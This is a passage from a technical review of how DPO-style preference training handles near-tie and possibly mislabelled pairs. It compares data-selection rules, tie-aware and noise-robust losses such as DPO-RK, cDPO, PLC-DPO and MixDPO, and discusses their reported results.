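| Random pairs | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |

Training on the pairs with the most negative implicit gaps left the model well below its starting point on all three datasets. Pairs with gaps near zero improved it, but less than random pairs did. Pairs with the largest gaps gave excellent results on HH and UltraFeedback but poor ones on TL;DR, so a large implicit gap doesn't guarantee that a pair is useful.

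Training on the 6,000 pairs with the largest implicit gaps beat training on 6,000 random pairs by 2.2 to 7.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, in all four combinations of model and dataset. Qi, Xu and Jin found an advantage for small-gap pairs instead, but it was much smaller.

The studies may conflict because they used different selectors. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset it would rank, so a strongly negative gap means that a label contradicts the pattern in the dataset's other labels, which is good evidence of an error. On HH, the pairs this selector found cut the win rate by 38 points, whereas the pairs with the most negative score gaps from the Skywork reward model did no measurable harm. Qi, Xu and Jin's selector had learned its preferences from other data, so a label can contradict those preferences and still fit the rest of its own dataset.

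The two studies also selected different shares of the data. Deng and colleagues' 2,000 most negative pairs are about 3% of UltraFeedback, compared with Qi, Xu and Jin's 10%, so the larger subset may dilute the harm from the most extreme pairs. A test on SHP fits this explanation. Reward models trained on the lowest 5% of pairs scored 62.8%, and adding the next 5% raised the score to 70.6%, above the 68.8% for a random 10%. Too little data is unlikely to explain the low score, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as 10% of the Skywork data.

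### Combining the two gaps

A rule that favours large score gaps and a rule that favours small implicit gaps can give opposite verdicts on the same pair. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the rules into one measure, the alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |d| - |m|$$

Here $d$ is the reward model's score gap and $m$ is the implicit gap, and the formula uses the absolute value of each. It is based on the equation behind DPO, in which the ideal policy's implicit gap equals the true difference in reward. If the reward model is accurate, the score gap is the target for the implicit gap, and the difference between them is how much the model still has to learn.

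The table shows the four combinations. Two use real pairs from Huang and colleagues' data. In one pair, the responses answer whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same thing, with a score gap of 6.9 and an implicit gap of 6.3. In the other, both responses agree to play a sentence game, with a score gap of 0.7 and an implicit gap of 0.8. The remaining two combinations take the score gap from one pair and the implicit gap from the other.

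| | Small implicit gap | Large implicit gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Large score gap** | 6.9 − 0.8 = 6.1. A clear difference the model has yet to learn. | 6.9 − 6.3 = 0.6. The model has already learned it, or disagrees with the scorer. |
| **Small score gap** | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. Near tie, with little to learn. | 0.7 − 6.3 = −5.6. The model has a strong preference that the scores don't support. |

The score-gap rule keeps the top row, and the implicit-gap rule keeps the left column. Alignment potential ranks only the top-left pair highly. A near tie's alignment potential can never be much above zero, because the measure adds nothing to the pair's small score gap. The measure therefore gives a reason to prefer pairs with small implicit gaps, but not pairs with small score gaps.

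The absolute values protect against some reward model errors. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the prompt contains a plot summary of the film *Zulu Dawn*, a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, and an instruction to respond "No answer" if the summary doesn't include the answer. The summary doesn't include it, but the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above "No answer". The language model preferred the correct response, with an implicit gap of −5.5.

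Subtracting the signed implicit gap gives $6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7$, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the mislabelled pair would be among the first chosen for training. Using absolute values gives 0.7, below the average of 1.3. Qi, Xu and Jin's signed ranking would also favour a pair with such a negative implicit gap, and a filter based only on the score gap would keep it.

Huang and colleagues checked this protection by having GPT-4 judge 1,000 of the pairs that each version ranked in the top tenth. GPT-4's judgments matched the labels more often when the ranking used absolute values. However, a pair also gets the same low rank as the Zulu example when the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong, even though such a pair could be especially useful.

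To test the measure, Huang and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models with SimPO on the top 40% of pairs. These models beat those trained on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate. Selecting pairs by the score gap or the implicit gap alone also helped, but less. The combined measure also did best when they trained Gemma with DPO. They put the two gaps on a common scale and multiply the implicit gap by a tuned weight before subtracting, so part of the combined measure's lead could come from having an extra setting to adjust.

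Diwan, Ergen and colleagues measured the gap by the difference in the two responses' average log probability per token, instead of DPO's implicit gap. They kept pairs with a large difference and also reported better models, but did not compare against a random subset. The source of the responses may explain the opposite results, since Huang and colleagues used answers from the models they were training, whereas UltraFeedback's came from many models.

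Huang and colleagues also prove a result that favours hard pairs. In a simplified setting, always training on the pair whose true gap differs most from its implicit gap takes less than half as many steps as picking pairs at random. But the proof assumes the learner sees exact preference probabilities, so there are no noisy labels. And if all DPO implicit gaps start at zero, this rule first picks the pair with the widest true gap.

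### Difficult pairs and wrong labels

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, rank pairs in nearly the same way as Qi, Xu and Jin but keep those at the opposite end of the ranking. They call a pair difficult if models trained on other pairs have a high DPO loss on it. This loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, which rises as the signed implicit gap $m$ falls, so the most difficult pairs have the most negative gaps.

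Their method, Selective DPO, splits a dataset in half, trains a model on each half, and measures each model's loss on the other half. It does this three times, averages the three losses for each pair, and trains the final model on the half of the dataset with the lowest averages. On UltraFeedback, Selective DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% with Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO, and 24.9% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2%. They took the ordinary DPO figures from the SimPO paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gain, but they also found that difficult pairs lowered performance in their own runs with four models and two datasets.

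In Qi, Xu and Jin's comparison, Selective DPO's selection beat a random tenth of the data on all four datasets for reward models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, but it never gave a better length-controlled win rate after DPO training. However, they kept only a tenth of the data for every method, and Gao, Li and colleagues report that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest ones and weakens the model. Gao and Li's team also trains its reference models on the dataset they rank, as Deng and colleagues do with their selector. Both studies found the lowest-ranked pairs harmful, which supports the idea that the selector's training data matters.

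Gao, Li and colleagues tested whether difficult pairs are harmful because their labels are wrong. They flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in Argilla's 7,000-pair dataset and trained Mistral on the result. If most of those labels had been wrong, flipping them should have made the harmful pairs useful, but the drop in performance remained.

In a separate test on UltraFeedback, flipping only the labels that conflicted with the reward model ArmoRM's scores raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. Selective DPO, which removes difficult pairs, raised it by 12.0 and 6.7 points, so flipping those labels recovered little of that gain.

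These results suggest that difficult pairs are not simply mislabelled, but they don't show that the labels are reliable. If 30% of the labels in a group are wrong, flipping every label makes 70% wrong, but if half are wrong, flipping leaves half wrong. The first test therefore suggests that no large majority of the difficult labels were wrong, but near ties with random labels could have produced the same result. The second test depends on ArmoRM, which may be unreliable on close pairs.

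Gao, Li and colleagues instead propose that difficult pairs are beyond what a model can learn. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of the Argilla data, starting with the easy pairs and adding more difficult ones, and estimated the share at which each model performed best.

| Model size | Best share of the data |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
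| 14 billion | 81% |

Mislabelled pairs should harm a larger model too, so the trend suggests that many of the extra pairs it could use were correctly labelled but hard to learn. Another possible explanation is that each model size had its own ranking, and a larger model may be better at placing mislabelled pairs at the very end. If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect ranking lets a developer keep 90% of the data, while a poor one scatters the errors more widely and requires an earlier cutoff.

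The examples support both explanations. In one pair, from around the point where Mistral's performance began to decline, the task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response is correct and the rejected one is far off, so the label is reliable even though a small model may struggle to learn from the pair. Among the most difficult pairs, Gao, Li and colleagues found some that were probably mislabelled. In one of these, the task is punctuation, but the chosen response adds a long, unrequested description of a coastal route.

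Difficulty also had little to do with the score gap. Gao, Li and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups and found that the distributions of score gaps overlapped heavily, with both ArmoRM's and GPT-4's scores. A difficult pair can therefore have a clear winner, like the addition problem, and removing it may make the model lose a skill. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 30.4% with ordinary DPO and 14.5% with Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the data instead of half raised accuracy to 28.6%. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, because the model often replied conversationally.

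Deng and colleagues found another sign that stronger models can use harder pairs. They selected pairs in which the prompt helped predict the chosen and rejected responses about equally. This measure differs from both gaps. For Meta's Instruct model, these pairs beat random ones by 5.5 points on UltraFeedback and 3.4 on Llama-UltraFeedback. For the base model, they beat random pairs by 1.6 points on UltraFeedback but trailed them by 0.5 on Llama-UltraFeedback.

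### Close pairs with more reliable labels

If a close pair is useful only when its label is informative, one option is to create close pairs with a likely winner. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) does this for mathematical reasoning. A model solves each of 450 problems with eight different strategies, such as working backwards or checking each step. An LLM judge then gives every solution a utility between 0 and 1 based on its correctness, efficiency and coherence.

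The model then tries to repair solutions with a utility below 0.4 without changing their strategy. Mohsin and colleagues keep a repair only if the judge gives it a higher utility. They train first on pairs that compare each problem's best strategy with the others, and then on 2,680 pairs that compare solutions using the same strategy. Most pairs in this second set compare a repaired solution with its original. They deliberately draw a quarter of the set from pairs whose utilities differ by less than 0.15.

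The way these pairs are made provides evidence about the label beyond the score gap. Suppose a repair improves a solution 80% of the time, and improvements and setbacks are equally large on average and equally hard to judge. If the judge gives both versions the same score, the repaired one still has an 80% chance of being better. For two unrelated answers with tied scores, the chance would be 50%. Keeping the strategy the same also removes many irrelevant differences that the model could otherwise learn.

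Mathematics also gives the judge something definite to check. The judge's utilities correlate at 0.85 with whether solutions are correct, and at only 0.23 with their length. But the 0.85 was measured across solutions of widely varying quality, so it is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy when utilities are within 0.15 of each other. Keeping a repair only when its score rises also selects for scoring errors in the repair's favour. The labels on these pairs are probably more accurate than those on ordinary near ties, but Mohsin and colleagues' overall correlation can't establish how often they are wrong.

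Training on the second set raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on the DeepMath benchmark from 66.1% to 69.8%. Three quarters of those pairs have wider margins, so the improvement doesn't show how much the close pairs contributed. With only a quarter of the second set, ordinary DPO with binary labels won slightly more held-out comparisons than Mohsin and colleagues' method, 46.8% to 45.6%. Their method was ahead with half the data, and with all of it led by 58.9% to 56.4%. They attribute this to fine distinctions needing more data, which is consistent with needing more examples when each label carries a weak signal.

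## Training losses that keep near ties

Making the labels on close pairs more reliable takes extra work, such as repairing solutions or collecting more votes. A developer can instead keep the same data and change the loss so that near ties affect the model less than clear wins do.

The losses differ mainly in the factor that scales each pair's gradient. In ordinary DPO, this factor is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward of the response labeled as preferred minus that of the rejected response.

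### Ties as a third outcome

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that also give ties a probability. In Rao and Kupper's model, a judge declares a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

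$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-m/2}\,P(\text{win})$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that equal responses tie half the time. With $\nu = 1$, Davidson's win probability simplifies to $\sigma(m/2)^2$, the probability that a response wins both of two independent Bradley-Terry votes, each at half the gap. A split vote counts as a tie. As the gap grows, ties become rare faster in Rao and Kupper's model, where their probability at an implicit gap of 4 is 5%, compared with 21% in Davidson's.

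The new losses, DPO-RK and DPO-D, are the negative log probability of the recorded outcome. For a pair marked as a tie, the pushes are

$$\text{DPO-RK: } \sigma(\alpha-m)-\sigma(\alpha+m), \qquad \text{DPO-D: } \sigma(-m/2)-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Both are zero when $m$ is zero, so a tie has no effect at the first training step. If training on other pairs later moves the tie's implicit gap away from zero, training on the tie pushes it back. Swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of $m$, so it doesn't matter which one the dataset lists as chosen.

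A model trained without ties can still strongly prefer one of two equally good responses. Chen and colleagues trained a translation model with ordinary DPO on clear pairs only, and it gave nearly all of 3,980 held-out ties a preference probability close to 0 or 1. That model used a $\beta$ of 0.1, where it also wrote translations three times too long, but the problem remained at a $\beta$ of 1.0. At that higher setting, the implicit gaps on held-out ties had a standard deviation of 7.9, and a gap of that size means a preference probability of 99.96%. Adding ties to ordinary DPO training reduced the standard deviation to 2.7, and DPO-RK reduced it to 1.7.

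Such strong preferences between equally good responses mean that the model has moved far from the reference policy for no benefit, though they needn't make the output worse, since either response is acceptable. The table gives each method's best result on Chinese-English translation and on summarization, along with the KL divergence from the reference policy. It leaves out the run with the overlong translations.

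| Training | Translation score (BLEURT) | KL | Summary win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
| DPO, clear pairs and ties | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| DPO-RK, clear pairs and ties | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| DPO-D, clear pairs and ties | 67.1 | 15 | 71.5% | 54 |

On translation, the tie-aware losses reversed the harm from adding ties and matched training on clear pairs at about half the divergence or less. The summarization results are noisier, because each win rate comes from 256 summaries and has a standard error of about 3 points. At a divergence of about 12, DPO-RK and DPO-D both won about 68% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO on clear pairs won 63.7% at a divergence of 10. Keeping ties therefore let training reach a given score with less divergence, but it didn't raise the best score.

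Chen and colleagues also checked whether the labels on their summarization ties contained any information by reversing all the labels and retraining with ordinary DPO. The win rate went from 58.6% to 60.9%, a change well within sampling error, so the labels were close to arbitrary.

Guo and colleagues built TODO on the same Rao-Kupper model with a smaller threshold of 0.5, which gives equal responses a 24% chance of a tie. They trained Mistral-7B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with exact ties replacing some of the clear pairs, and on votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs with a clear winner, and MT-Bench scores.

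| Training data | DPO accuracy | TODO accuracy | DPO MT-Bench | TODO MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% | 5.94 | 5.85 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% | 5.50 | 5.52 |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% | 5.71 | 5.83 |

When trained on data with ties, TODO did better than DPO on all four measures. Its advantage is small over DPO trained without ties, which is the relevant comparison for a developer choosing between TODO and discarding the ties. On UltraFeedback the two scored about the same (76.4% each, and 5.96 against 5.94), although TODO had a fifth fewer clear pairs. On Chatbot Arena, TODO led by 1.0 percentage point and 0.33 points.

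Some of TODO's advantage over DPO is unrelated to ties. Guo and colleagues also averaged scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and TODO scored higher than DPO for both Mistral and Llama at every share of ties from 0 to 30%. The largest lead, 71.0 against 66.2 for Mistral, came from training on data with no ties. On such data, the methods differ only in the threshold $\alpha$, which increases the push on clear pairs.

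### Softer targets

Another option is to keep two outcomes but lower the certainty of the label. Mitchell's conservative DPO, or cDPO, does this by label smoothing, which gives each label a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \text{push} = \sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$$

This is the average push from the earlier calculation, applied to a single label. It reaches zero at a finite gap, so a model that memorizes one label can no longer keep lowering its loss by widening the gap.

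Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{push} = \sigma(-m)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The extra term makes every push larger than in ordinary DPO. If labels really flip with probability $\varepsilon$, the average push over correct and flipped labels equals the push from clean labels. The loss is therefore unbiased, but it is noisier, and its push never reaches zero.

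A single $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset works poorly for near ties. At the first step, cDPO multiplies every push by $1-2\varepsilon$, which acts like a lower learning rate and leaves the weight of near ties relative to clear pairs unchanged. Later in training, cDPO stops widening the implicit gap at the same value for every pair. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ that value is 1.39, but the ideal is 0.20 for a near tie with a 45% chance of a flipped label and 3.89 for a clear pair with a 2% chance. Choosing $\varepsilon$ to suit the near ties would be worse. At $\varepsilon = 0.45$, cDPO would hold clear pairs to a gap of 0.20, and rDPO would start with a push of 5.0 on every pair, ten times that of ordinary DPO.

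Results are mixed. Cho and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback Binarized, which contains many exact ties, and cDPO lost to ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that a baseline they call rDPO beat DPO by 0.4 to 1.8 points in length-controlled win rate on four models, but the formula they print for it is label smoothing, as in cDPO. Their pairs were the best and worst of five responses, so near ties were probably less common.

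Soft labels avoid the single rate by giving each pair its own target. If $q$ is the probability that the labelled winner is better, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \text{push} = q-\sigma(m)$$

If $q$ is correct, the push starts at 0.5 minus the pair's flip probability and reaches zero at the pair's ideal gap. In the earlier batch of 32 clear pairs and 32 near ties, correct soft labels would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 5.2 to 11.5. Dropping the near ties would raise it slightly more but would require a threshold. For an exact tie, the push is $0.5-\sigma(m)$, the same form as in DPO-D.

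The difficulty is getting a good value of $q$. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists several sources. A developer can average the votes of several annotators, query an LLM judge repeatedly, ask the judge for a number, or use the probabilities it gives to each verdict. A developer can also use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert a reward model's score gap into a probability.

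Each source has problems. A judge's errors are highly correlated across repeated queries, so ten identical verdicts may come from one bias. The Bradley-Terry formula is accurate only if the scores are on a suitable scale. In the earlier example with $s = 1$ and $\tau = 2$, it gives a 95% chance that a label is correct at a score gap of 3, close to the true figure of 96%. On a dataset whose responses are closer in quality ($\tau = 0.5$), it still gives 95% at that gap, but only 76% of the labels are correct.

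Kim and colleagues allow for errors in $q$ itself. Their method, DPO-PRO, computes the loss at the least favourable probability $p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho$$

where $\rho$ sets how far $p$ may stray from $q$. The least favourable value always lies on the side that contradicts the model's current preference. Except where $p$ would pass 0 or 1, the result is the soft-label loss plus a penalty of $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|$. The penalty is strongest when $q$ is close to 0.5.

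This penalty works much like a filter for near ties. With $\rho = 0.04$, it outweighs the soft label for any $q$ between about 0.40 and 0.60, so the implicit gaps of those pairs stay at zero. A pair with $q = 0.95$ still reaches a gap of about 2.3. But if a pair has a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues report that DPO-PRO withstands noisy preferences better than existing DPO variants. However, their UltraFeedback test used the same noise rate for all pairs, so it doesn't represent errors that concentrate on near ties.

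### Margins that depend on the gap

Afra Amini, Tim Vieira and Ryan Cotterell's DPO with an offset (ODPO) demands a wider implicit gap from pairs with a clearer winner. It subtracts an offset $\Delta$, which grows with the score gap, inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(m-\Delta), \qquad \text{push} = \sigma(\Delta-m)$$

An offset doesn't reduce the gradient weight of a near tie, which still starts at about 0.5 when $\Delta$ is close to zero and never reaches zero. Instead, it raises the weight of clear pairs, which starts at 0.88 with an offset of 2. The starting weight can't exceed 1, so a clear pair can have at most twice the weight of a tie at the first step.

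An offset helps more later in training, when the gradients from clear pairs would otherwise shrink and leave mostly noise. At an implicit reward gap of 2.5, a clear pair has a gradient weight of 0.08 in ordinary DPO and 0.38 with an offset of 2, so offsets may help keep near ties from dominating late updates. However, in Guo and colleagues' comparison on UltraFeedback without ties, DPO with an offset (ODPO) barely differed from DPO, with 76.8% accuracy against 76.4% and an MT-Bench score of 5.95 against 5.94. They didn't test ODPO on data with ties.

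γ-PO, a method from Sun, Wu and their team, sets the margin from the model's implicit gaps and needs no scores. For each batch, it chooses margins $\gamma_i$ that lower the loss, with a penalty for making them too unequal. Reducing a margin lowers the loss most where the implicit gap is small or negative, so those pairs get smaller margins and weaker updates.

Sun and colleagues describe this as label smoothing that adapts to each pair. The comparison holds for the strength of the push, because a smaller margin and a larger $\varepsilon$ both weaken it. But their formula matches the values of the two losses, and it gives a negative $\varepsilon$ when the margin shrinks for a pair with a positive implicit gap. Unlike smoothing, γ-PO also keeps pushing however large the gap becomes.

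They mainly tested γ-PO with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy. γ-PO raised length-controlled win rates by 1.1 to 5.7 points on four models and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, by 2.2 to 6.7 points. Cho and colleagues found no such gain over ordinary DPO. In their 57 comparisons across several models, datasets and benchmarks, γ-PO's win rate averaged 49.7%. One possible reason is that all implicit gaps in DPO start at zero, so γ-PO can't distinguish pairs at first, whereas SimPO's gaps already vary at the first step.

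Khorasani and colleagues' UNM-DPO uses human ratings of preference strength and also allows some prompts to have noisier preferences than others. Let $c$ be a margin that grows with the rated strength, and $h$ a scale between 0.5 and 2 for the prompt. The two versions of the method replace the implicit gap in the DPO loss with

$$\text{advantage-only: } \frac{m}{h}-c, \qquad \text{whole-residual: } \frac{m-c}{h}$$

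The order of operations determines whether noise changes the required gap. The first expression is positive only when the implicit gap exceeds $ch$, so the model needs a stronger preference on a noisier prompt. In the whole-residual version, the required gap is $c$ for every prompt, and a larger $h$ only weakens the push. In this version, a weak preference with $c = 1$ on a noisy prompt with $h = 2$ starts with a push of 0.31, while a strong preference with $c = 3$ on a clear prompt with $h = 0.5$ starts at almost 2.0. The second push is more than six times the first, well beyond the ratio an offset alone can produce.

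Learning $h$ is difficult because most prompts have only one pair, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single comparison can't determine a prompt's scale. They therefore split the prompts into five groups and train five trial models, each on four of the groups. They compute each pair's implicit gap with the model that hasn't seen its prompt, and train a small network to predict $h$ from the prompt. They caution that the result may reflect errors of the trial models as well as uncertainty among annotators.

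Khorasani and colleagues got their best results from a version that also divides each response's log probability ratio by its length. On HelpSteer3, it won 68.0% of comparisons with DPO on one set of 400 prompts and 65.3% on another of 800, with shorter answers on average. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. This version combines three changes to the loss, so these figures don't show how much the margins or the prompt scale contribute. They also provide little evidence about true ties, which the researchers removed before training.

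### A different loss for each kind of pair

Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO decides during training whether a label looks clean, flipped or tied. It starts from the pair's implicit gap, subtracts a running average of recent gaps and divides by their standard deviation. The result, $z$, sets three weights, in proportion to

$$w_{\text{clean}} \propto \pi_c\,e^{z/a}, \qquad w_{\text{flip}} \propto \pi_f\,e^{-z/a}, \qquad w_{\text{tie}} \propto \pi_t\,e^{-|z|/b}$$

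where $\pi_c$, $\pi_f$ and $\pi_t$ are starting weights, and $a$ and $b$ control how quickly the weights change with $z$. The weights then combine three losses. A clean label has the ordinary DPO loss and a flipped one has the DPO loss with the responses swapped. The loss for a tie is $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which pulls the implicit gap towards zero from either side.

PLC-DPO uses ordinary DPO for the first 7% of training steps. It then mixes the corrected loss with the DPO loss, and gives the corrected loss more influence when one of the three weights is clearly the largest.

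The design seems better suited to flipped labels than to ties. If the starting weights are equal, a pair at $z = 0$ has a weight of one third in each state. Because no state has more weight than the others, training falls back on ordinary DPO. A near tie also may not be at $z = 0$. As training widens the gaps on clear pairs, the running average rises, and a pair whose gap has stayed at zero ends up with a negative $z$. PLC-DPO then treats it as a possible flip.

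Cho and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The flip weight averaged 0.194 on exact ties and 0.127 on other pairs, while the tie weight was only slightly higher on ties, at 0.094 against 0.084. The flip weight also identified ties better than the tie weight did. Removing the tie state lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 57.6%, whereas removing the flip state lowered it to 51.6%.

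A flip weight can still protect against a tie because the swapped loss partly cancels the ordinary one. Cho and colleagues tested this by replacing up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with exact ties. They compared both PLC-DPO and RE-PO, a method that can only keep or reverse a label, with DPO trained on the same data. Each figure is an average over three benchmarks.

| Pairs replaced with ties | RE-PO win rate against DPO | PLC-DPO win rate against DPO |
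|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8% | 58.3% |
| 5% | 45.1% | 60.7% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 68.5% |

PLC-DPO's lead over DPO clearly grows as ties become more common. But DPO was trained on the same ties, so the lead would also grow if DPO got worse and PLC-DPO stayed the same. The test didn't include a model trained without the ties, so it doesn't show that keeping them and using PLC-DPO works better than discarding them.

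Relying on the model's own implicit gaps can also reinforce the model's mistakes. If it learns early in training to prefer long answers, a correct label that favours a short answer looks flipped. PLC-DPO then reverses the label, which strengthens the preference for length. In Cho and colleagues' ablation, the average win rate against DPO fell to 48.9% without the initial DPO phase and the confidence check, which suggests that acting on early estimates can do damage.

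With these safeguards, after the researchers flipped 20% of labels, the average flip weight was 0.473 on those pairs and 0.197 on the others. On unaltered data, pairs with high flip weights tended to be ones where a separate reward model scored the rejected response higher. Extending the DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training barely changed the detection of flips and raised the win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. But random flips are easier to detect than consistent bias, because the rest of the data contradicts them. If a biased judge labelled the whole dataset, the model would learn the bias, and correct labels would look like errors.

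Pang and colleagues use the score gap to separate pairs in MixDPO. If the gap is at least a threshold $t$, the pair has the ordinary DPO loss. If it is smaller, MixDPO ignores the rejected response and applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the chosen one, with the loss

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,k}\mid x,\,y_{w,<k})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_{w,k}$ is its $k$th token. In practice, training has two stages. The first applies DPO to the clear pairs, ordered from the widest gap to the narrowest, and the second applies SFT to the close pairs.

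With SFT, a flipped label on a near tie does very little harm, because the model imitates a response that is about as good as the other. SFT also avoids likelihood displacement on these pairs. But two equally bad responses are also a tie, and the model will imitate one of them.

For UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, which sends 7,387 pairs to SFT, nearly all of them exact ties. The table shows results for their two main models. The Arena-Hard figures don't count ties as wins.

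| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.14% | 4.72% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.67% | 6.71% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

Pang and colleagues write that MixDPO consistently outperforms the other methods, but on Arena-Hard their Llama model did worse with MixDPO than with plain DPO, even when a tie counts as half a win (26.3% against 31.2%). Longer answers probably explain part of Llama's large gain in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, since correcting for length reduces the figure from 36.65% to 14.42%.

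MixDPO also differs from plain DPO in the order of the data, so another of Pang and colleagues' comparisons is the fairest test of keeping near ties. They ran the same sorted DPO stage on the clear pairs, then continued with DPO on the close pairs, switched to SFT on them, or stopped. Switching to SFT gave a notably higher length-controlled win rate than stopping, but a slightly lower raw win rate. This is the most direct evidence here that near ties can be worth keeping, though the benefit may come from ending with SFT on decent answers, whichever pairs they come from. Ending with SFT on chosen responses from clear pairs would have tested that.

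Raising the threshold made the results collapse.

| Threshold | Pairs sent to SFT | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| 1.0 | 18,653 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.80% | 2.61% |

At a threshold of 1.5, half the pairs go to SFT, and the raw win rate is well below the 10.19% the model had before any preference training. The long final SFT stage probably overwrites what the model learned from DPO. Lost preference information is unlikely to explain so large a drop, because the DPO stage still uses the clearer half of the data. MixDPO may therefore work only when near ties are a small part of the dataset.

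The choice of scorer mattered much less in one test by Pang and colleagues on the Instruct version of Llama-3-8B. The length-controlled win rate was 29.0% when they selected the close pairs with reward model scores and 29.5% when they used ratings from GPT-4o-mini, compared with 19.5% for DPO.

### Which losses need a reliable score gap

The table compares the push on one near tie that has a score gap of 0.2 and a 45% chance of a flipped label. It gives the push at the first step and after the implicit gap has reached 1 in the label's direction. A negative push moves the gap back towards zero.

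| Loss | Push at $m=0$ | Push at $m=1$ | Needs a reliable score gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.27 | No |
| DPO-RK, marked as a tie | 0 | −0.37 | To mark ties, unless people mark them |
| DPO-D, marked as a tie | 0 | −0.12 | To mark ties, unless people mark them |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.30 | 0.07 | No |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.83 | 0.60 | No |
| Soft label, $q = 0.55$ | 0.05 | −0.18 | Yes, or several votes per pair |
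| Offset of 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.31 | Yes |
| UNM-DPO, $c = 1$ and $h = 2$ | 0.31 | 0.25 | Yes, as ratings of strength |
| PLC-DPO, if fully in the tie state | 0 | −0.73 | No |
| MixDPO | SFT only | SFT only | To mark close pairs |

γ-PO isn't in the table because its push depends on the rest of the batch, but it doesn't need scores either.

Methods that use scores differ in how sensitive they are to scoring errors. Suppose a scorer rates the worse response 3 points higher because it sounds confident. Ordinary DPO starts with a push of 0.5 towards the worse response. A soft label of 0.95 lowers this slightly, to 0.45, but an offset of 3 raises it to 0.95 and keeps the push strong until the model firmly prefers the wrong answer. DPO-RK, which would count the pair as a clear win, starts at 0.75. The opposite mistake, treating a real difference as a tie, only loses the information in that label. If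 the scores can identify close pairs but are unreliable at wide gaps, marking ties or using cautious soft labels is therefore safer than adding offsets.

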